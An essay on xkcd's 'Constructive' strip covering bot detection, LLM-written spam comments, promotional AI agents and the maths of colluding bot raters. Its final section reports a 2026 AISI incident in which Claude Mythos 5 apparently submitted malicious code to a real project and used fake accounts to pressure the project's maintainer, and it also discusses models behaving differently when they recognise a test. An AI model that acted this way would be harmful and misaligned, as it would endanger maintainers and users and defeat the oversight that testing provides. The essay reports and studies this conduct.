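The obvious weakness is the persona, since the researchers wrote it and the models did much worse without it. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, avoided this by asking ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions. They ran the test in Finnish and predicted that the model would fail. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign that they were talking to a person, and those who relied on language were wrong more often than right. With so few games, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability among judges to tell the model from a human.

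Neither experiment closely resembles a comment section. An interrogator can ask questions and knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine, while someone reading comments usually doesn't ask questions or know that a machine wrote any of them. Product reviews are more similar to comments, and in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) people separated real reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8 per cent accuracy, about the same as chance. The result was less clear for group discussion. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 LLMs into shared conversations, and participants sometimes mistook the models for people but could still recognize some human traits.

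"Nobody can tell" is also too strong if it includes software. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, in which the human judges had been right 55 per cent of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89 per cent of the time. However, the best detectors were newer than the chatbots they judged, which may have helped them. On the product reviews, LLM judges did no better than people.

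These experiments leave out a further weakness of spam, which is that it has to mention what the spammer is selling, however human the rest of the comment sounds. The scam link helped to expose the flattering comment of 2024, and the casino address exposed Eden's three comments.

### Whether a joke can be a forecast

Stross gave a mechanism and a condition, so readers could check his reasoning and Liberman could object that the evidence pointed the other way. Munroe gave neither a date nor a method. The joke depends on Cueball having wanted good comments all along, and it would work just as well if no helpful spambot had ever appeared. Hindsight also makes the strip look prescient. By October 2010 Munroe had drawn about 800 strips, many about technology, and readers naturally bring up the ones that fit the news.

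A reader in 2010 could still have reasonably inferred from the strip that a site which demanded helpful comments would get some from spammers. Most blog comments were already spam. Abu-Nimeh and Chen (2010) examined more than a million comments from two weeks of June 2009 and classed over 75 per cent as spam. Spammers had also hired people to solve CAPTCHAs, which showed that they would meet whatever entry requirement a site set, as cheaply as they could. In 2010, the cheapest way to produce helpful comments would again have been to hire people.

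The strip gave no indication of when such bots would arrive. In 2012, the best spam comment Nisley had seen got its fluent English from advertising copy taken from a real company's website, and the first comments that bloggers attributed to ChatGPT came more than ten years after the strip. A reader who took Megan's question as a forecast would also have expected spammers to develop the bots, but they did little of the work that made them possible.

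## The view that passing a test of behaviour proves too little

Once a program can read a CAPTCHA's warped letters, a pass shows only that the visitor could read them, not that the visitor is a person. On a third reading, the strip shows that every test that judges someone or something only by what it does has this weakness. Once Megan's bots can write constructive comments, Cueball can no longer use the comment test to tell whether a person or a bot wrote a comment.

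Cueball can answer that he never wanted to know what a pass fails to prove. The objection matters to him only if a pass also fails to establish something he does want. He needs the comments that users approve to be good, newcomers to keep writing good comments after they are admitted, and raters to be honest, but the test doesn't guarantee any of these.

### Who has used the strip this way

The clearest documented case is a comment on Lemmy, in a discussion of what would happen to AI systems trained on Reddit posts if bots had written many of those posts. One user hoped for good AI content filters and proposed to "fight fire with fire". Another replied that AIs were pretty bad at recognizing AI-written content and linked to *Constructive*. Somebody offered a commercial detector as a counterexample, and was told that the existence of a tool doesn't mean it is any good.

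The user who posted the link didn't explain it, but probably meant that a filter can't catch a bot that writes as well as a person. This is too strong as a claim about software, since GPTZero usually picked out the machine in the test by Hager and colleagues.

In an earlier mention, from February 2012, a reader who signed as ChristianO listed *Constructive* as one of two further xkcd strips about CAPTCHAs, under a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, but made no argument. Another reader in that thread, mjk, illustrated the point better without mentioning the strip. He had once stopped a spambot for quite a while with a "captcha" that always showed the word "Foo" in easy-to-read letters. A third reader, Jonadab, explained that simple spambots look for sites with no CAPTCHA, so almost any obstacle stops them, but that a popular site has to expect bots built specially for it. The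 "Foo" test worked because no spammer had bothered to program a bot to pass it, so typing "Foo" was never evidence of a human mind.

No scholarly paper or AI safety report appears to use the strip for this argument. The best evidence comes from people writing about programming, forums and spam, and applying it to Cueball's system is an inference.

### Ratings and accuracy

Cueball's raters judge whether a comment is constructive, but a constructive comment can still be false. The Lemmy user who expected people to reward whatever appealed to them also predicted that ratings would split along ideological lines, because people mark down even constructive comments from the other side. Another user called this an implementation flaw and said Slashdot's rating system still worked.

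Programming questions are a good place to check how far ratings follow accuracy, because code either works or doesn't. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and found errors in 52 per cent of its answers. They then asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of those preferred answers were wrong. They failed to recognize a wrong answer 39 per cent of the time.

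These raters were probably more careful than those in a comment section would be. They all tried code from at least one answer. Seven said that ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations had made them believe a wrong answer, and knowing the topic made no significant difference. One participant said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

The same programmers preferred the human answer about 65 per cent of the time, and on average rated the human answers more correct. So their ratings did reflect accuracy to some extent, but a study of 12 people is too small to show how much.

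In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 203 of 300 ratings. They also recorded whether they thought each ChatGPT answer was correct. The correlation between the two judgements was only 0.26, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers concluded that developers had based their preferences mainly on how readable and informative an answer was. So a developer could prefer an answer without being convinced that it was right.

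Both studies used GPT-3.5, and current models make far fewer programming mistakes. But a spammer wants to promote his product rather than be accurate, and a better model will make his recommendation more convincing whether or not the product is any good.

More raters wouldn't solve this. The formula Munroe explained for Reddit gives a more precise estimate of how many readers approve of a comment as the votes come in, but if most readers share a weakness for polite and thorough answers, the comment they approve of may still be wrong.

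### Good conduct at the door

Kyle Kingsbury helps run a server with about 600 members on Mastodon, a social network made up of many independent sites. He describes the members as queer leatherfolk, and newcomers have to write a sentence or two about themselves and their connection to that scene. Kingsbury (2025) reports in *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* that this requirement had kept out all but a handful of spam accounts in almost six years.

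Then an account called "mrfr" applied, writing in full sentences, naming particular interests and mentioning consent. Kingsbury thought the application sounded slightly like an LLM, but so did some applications from real people, and he approved it. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for a market research company's material on graphene batteries.

Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, and each application suited its server. On a server with seven users, the applicant claimed to love experimental art and unconventional digital spaces. On one called ni.hil.ist, the applicant claimed to love irony and "existential reflection", and the moderators rejected the application. Kingsbury strongly suspected that the company or a subcontractor was using an LLM to assess each server and write the application. He had called the company to ask but had not heard back.

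Another of his posts, *The Future of Comments is Lie₦*, helps explain why the question had worked for so long. Before LLMs, spammers wrote tailored messages only for valuable victims, such as employees they could fool with a message that seemed to come from a colleague. A small Mastodon server wasn't worth the trouble, so its question, like the word "Foo", kept spammers out by requiring a little more work than they cared to do.

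Kingsbury called the attack naive in other ways. The shared name let moderators on different servers recognize it, all the links led to one website, and the accounts posted obvious spam without first pretending to be members. He expected later bots to build a believable personality before they advertised anything. Moderators could reject every application that sounded as if an LLM had written it, but that would shut out real people, some of whom have few other places to go.

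The comment test is harder than Kingsbury's question, because a newcomer has to respond to other people's comments and several users judge the result. But it still covers only what the newcomer writes while trying to get in. A spammer can post good comments until the test ends, then advertise.

Some spammers don't need to wait, because they put the advertisement inside the helpful comment. By May 2024 a service called ReplyGuy was offering to mention a customer's product on Reddit "in conversations naturally". According to 404 Media, the customer typed a company name and a web address, the service suggested keywords, and its software looked for discussions to join. One example on its website was a long comment about a debt consolidation programme. The service also told customers that many of its replies would get "lots of upvotes".

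A later tool, Astral, does the same job by operating a web browser. Gizmodo's *Oh No, This Startup Is Using AI Agents to Flood Reddit* describes a video in which Astral finds posts about user research on a product managers' forum and writes a reply that promotes a product without sounding too much like a sales pitch. Astral's founder said it could also get past CAPTCHAs.

Cueball might be happy with some of these comments. A person who asks for text-to-speech software may be glad to hear of a product that works, even from its maker. But the reader mistakes the comment for a disinterested opinion. Someone in debt who reads a friendly account of a consolidation programme can't tell from the text whether the writer chose the programme because it was good or because its owner had paid. Raters see the same text, so they can't tell either.

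People also sell accounts. 404 Media quotes a YouTuber who advised marketers to buy an old Reddit account "with a lot of trust", because moderators are less likely to remove an obvious advertisement from it. The seller may have earned that trust honestly. A Lemmy user described another way to get a trusted account, in which bots copy parts of popular comments and post them elsewhere in the same discussion to collect upvotes before the account is used for spam. The comment test would likewise approve an account, and the site couldn't be sure who was using it a month later.

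### When the raters are bots

The comment test also relies on honest raters. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) calls dishonest votes on question-and-answer sites "voting spam". These votes may push a bad answer up or a good one down. A simple model shows how much harm these votes could do to Cueball.

Suppose that the site picks five raters at random for each comment and goes by the majority. Suppose also that the spammer's bots always approve his spam and that honest users always reject it. Spam then passes whenever at least three of the five raters are bots. If *p* is the share of bots among all raters, and the site has many raters to choose from, the chance of this is

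10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms are the chances of drawing exactly three, four and five bots. The table gives the results, with a panel of 25 for comparison.

| Share of bots among raters | Spam passes with 5 raters | Spam passes with 25 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

A larger panel protects the site very well while bots are a small minority, but makes things worse once they are the majority, because they are then more likely to outvote the humans on the panel. The bots could also vote down every comment by a real newcomer, and the same percentages would then give the newcomer's chance of rejection.

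Every bot that gets in becomes a rater and improves the next bot's chances. A spammer might submit accounts in batches of 1,000 to a site with 800 people and 200 bots, where five raters judge a spam comment from each account. About 58 of the first batch would get in, raising the bots' share from 20 to 24 per cent. The next three batches would add about 97, 173 and 313 bots, after which bots would make up 51 per cent of the raters and most new spam would pass. This assumes that the site never expels anyone, that no real people join, and that new members start rating at once.

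The spammer can begin more easily by having his bots write helpful comments, so that honest users vote them in. The bots can then approve his spam later. Cueball has said that he would welcome such bots, but letting them in would also give each of them a vote.

Counting accounts may also understate the danger, since a program can rate all day. If each bot rated ten times as many comments as each person, bots would cast half of all ratings with only one in eleven accounts. The site could prevent this by choosing the raters itself and limiting how often each one rates.

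Collusion matters more than automation here. In the model, with five raters, if 20 per cent of the pool were bots rating at random, spam would get through less than 1 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent were, it would still get through only 16 per cent of the time. A site could also catch these bots with control comments, similar to reCaptcha's control words. Colluding bots would be much harder to catch this way, because they could rate the control comments correctly and give false ratings only to their owner's spam.

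### A test that never ends

Cueball has a good reply to much of this: other users rate the newcomer's comments later, and nothing in the strip suggests that they ever stop. If users kept rating every comment, and the site removed accounts whose ratings fell too low, a bot would have to stay helpful to keep its account. The mrfr account would have been removed soon after the first post about batteries, and an account that changed hands would have to satisfy the same raters as before.

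The reply holds as long as honest users cast most of the ratings, those users can see what is wrong with a bad comment, and a new account costs a spammer more than he can earn from it before he loses it.

The cost is the hardest of these to arrange. If a site required ten helpful comments before it trusted an account, and removed a bot after its first advertisement, it would get ten helpful comments for each advertisement. Cueball might think that fair, although his users would have to read and rate all eleven. Ten LLM-written comments cost very little, and the spammer would carry on if one advertisement earned him more than that. Kingsbury makes a similar point about applications, which "only need to work often enough to be cost-effective".

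Readers of his post suggested ways to make spamming less profitable. Tim Bray said that his server, CoSocial.ca, charged members $50 a year, and he doubted that any spammer's business could survive that. The fee works even if the bot writes perfectly, but it also keeps out people who can't afford it. Another reader, indrora, described forums that confine newcomers to an introductory area until the moderators accept them. These forums may then make them take part daily for another year before they can follow links or see pictures. If a site applied the same delay to posting links, passing the test would be worth much less to a spammer.

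Continuous rating does less against advertising that readers like. Reddit users already vote on comments for as long as a discussion is open, and ReplyGuy presented their votes as a selling point. Reddit stopped most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's creator had shown as examples by banning them. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company would treat this kind of activity as spam or content manipulation. Reddit was in effect judging who had arranged the comments and why, which Cueball's raters never have to consider.

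If bots already control the ratings, testing forever makes matters worse, because the bots would keep approving one another and the ratings of people who objected would fall. Kingsbury expected something milder on Mastodon, where networks of bots would reply warmly to one another to confuse the moderators.

### AI models that recognize tests

Developers who test AI models have a comparable problem, though none of the sources compares it with the strip. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned, about the older model, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A case closer to Cueball's forum occurred in July 2026,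 when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, much as a spammer's bots might vote for his comments. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it also often attacked where it said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. A spambot trying to join Cueball's forum differs in that its owner has every reason to make it behave better during the test. Newer models also behaved better in the AISI scenario, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's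 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being tested.
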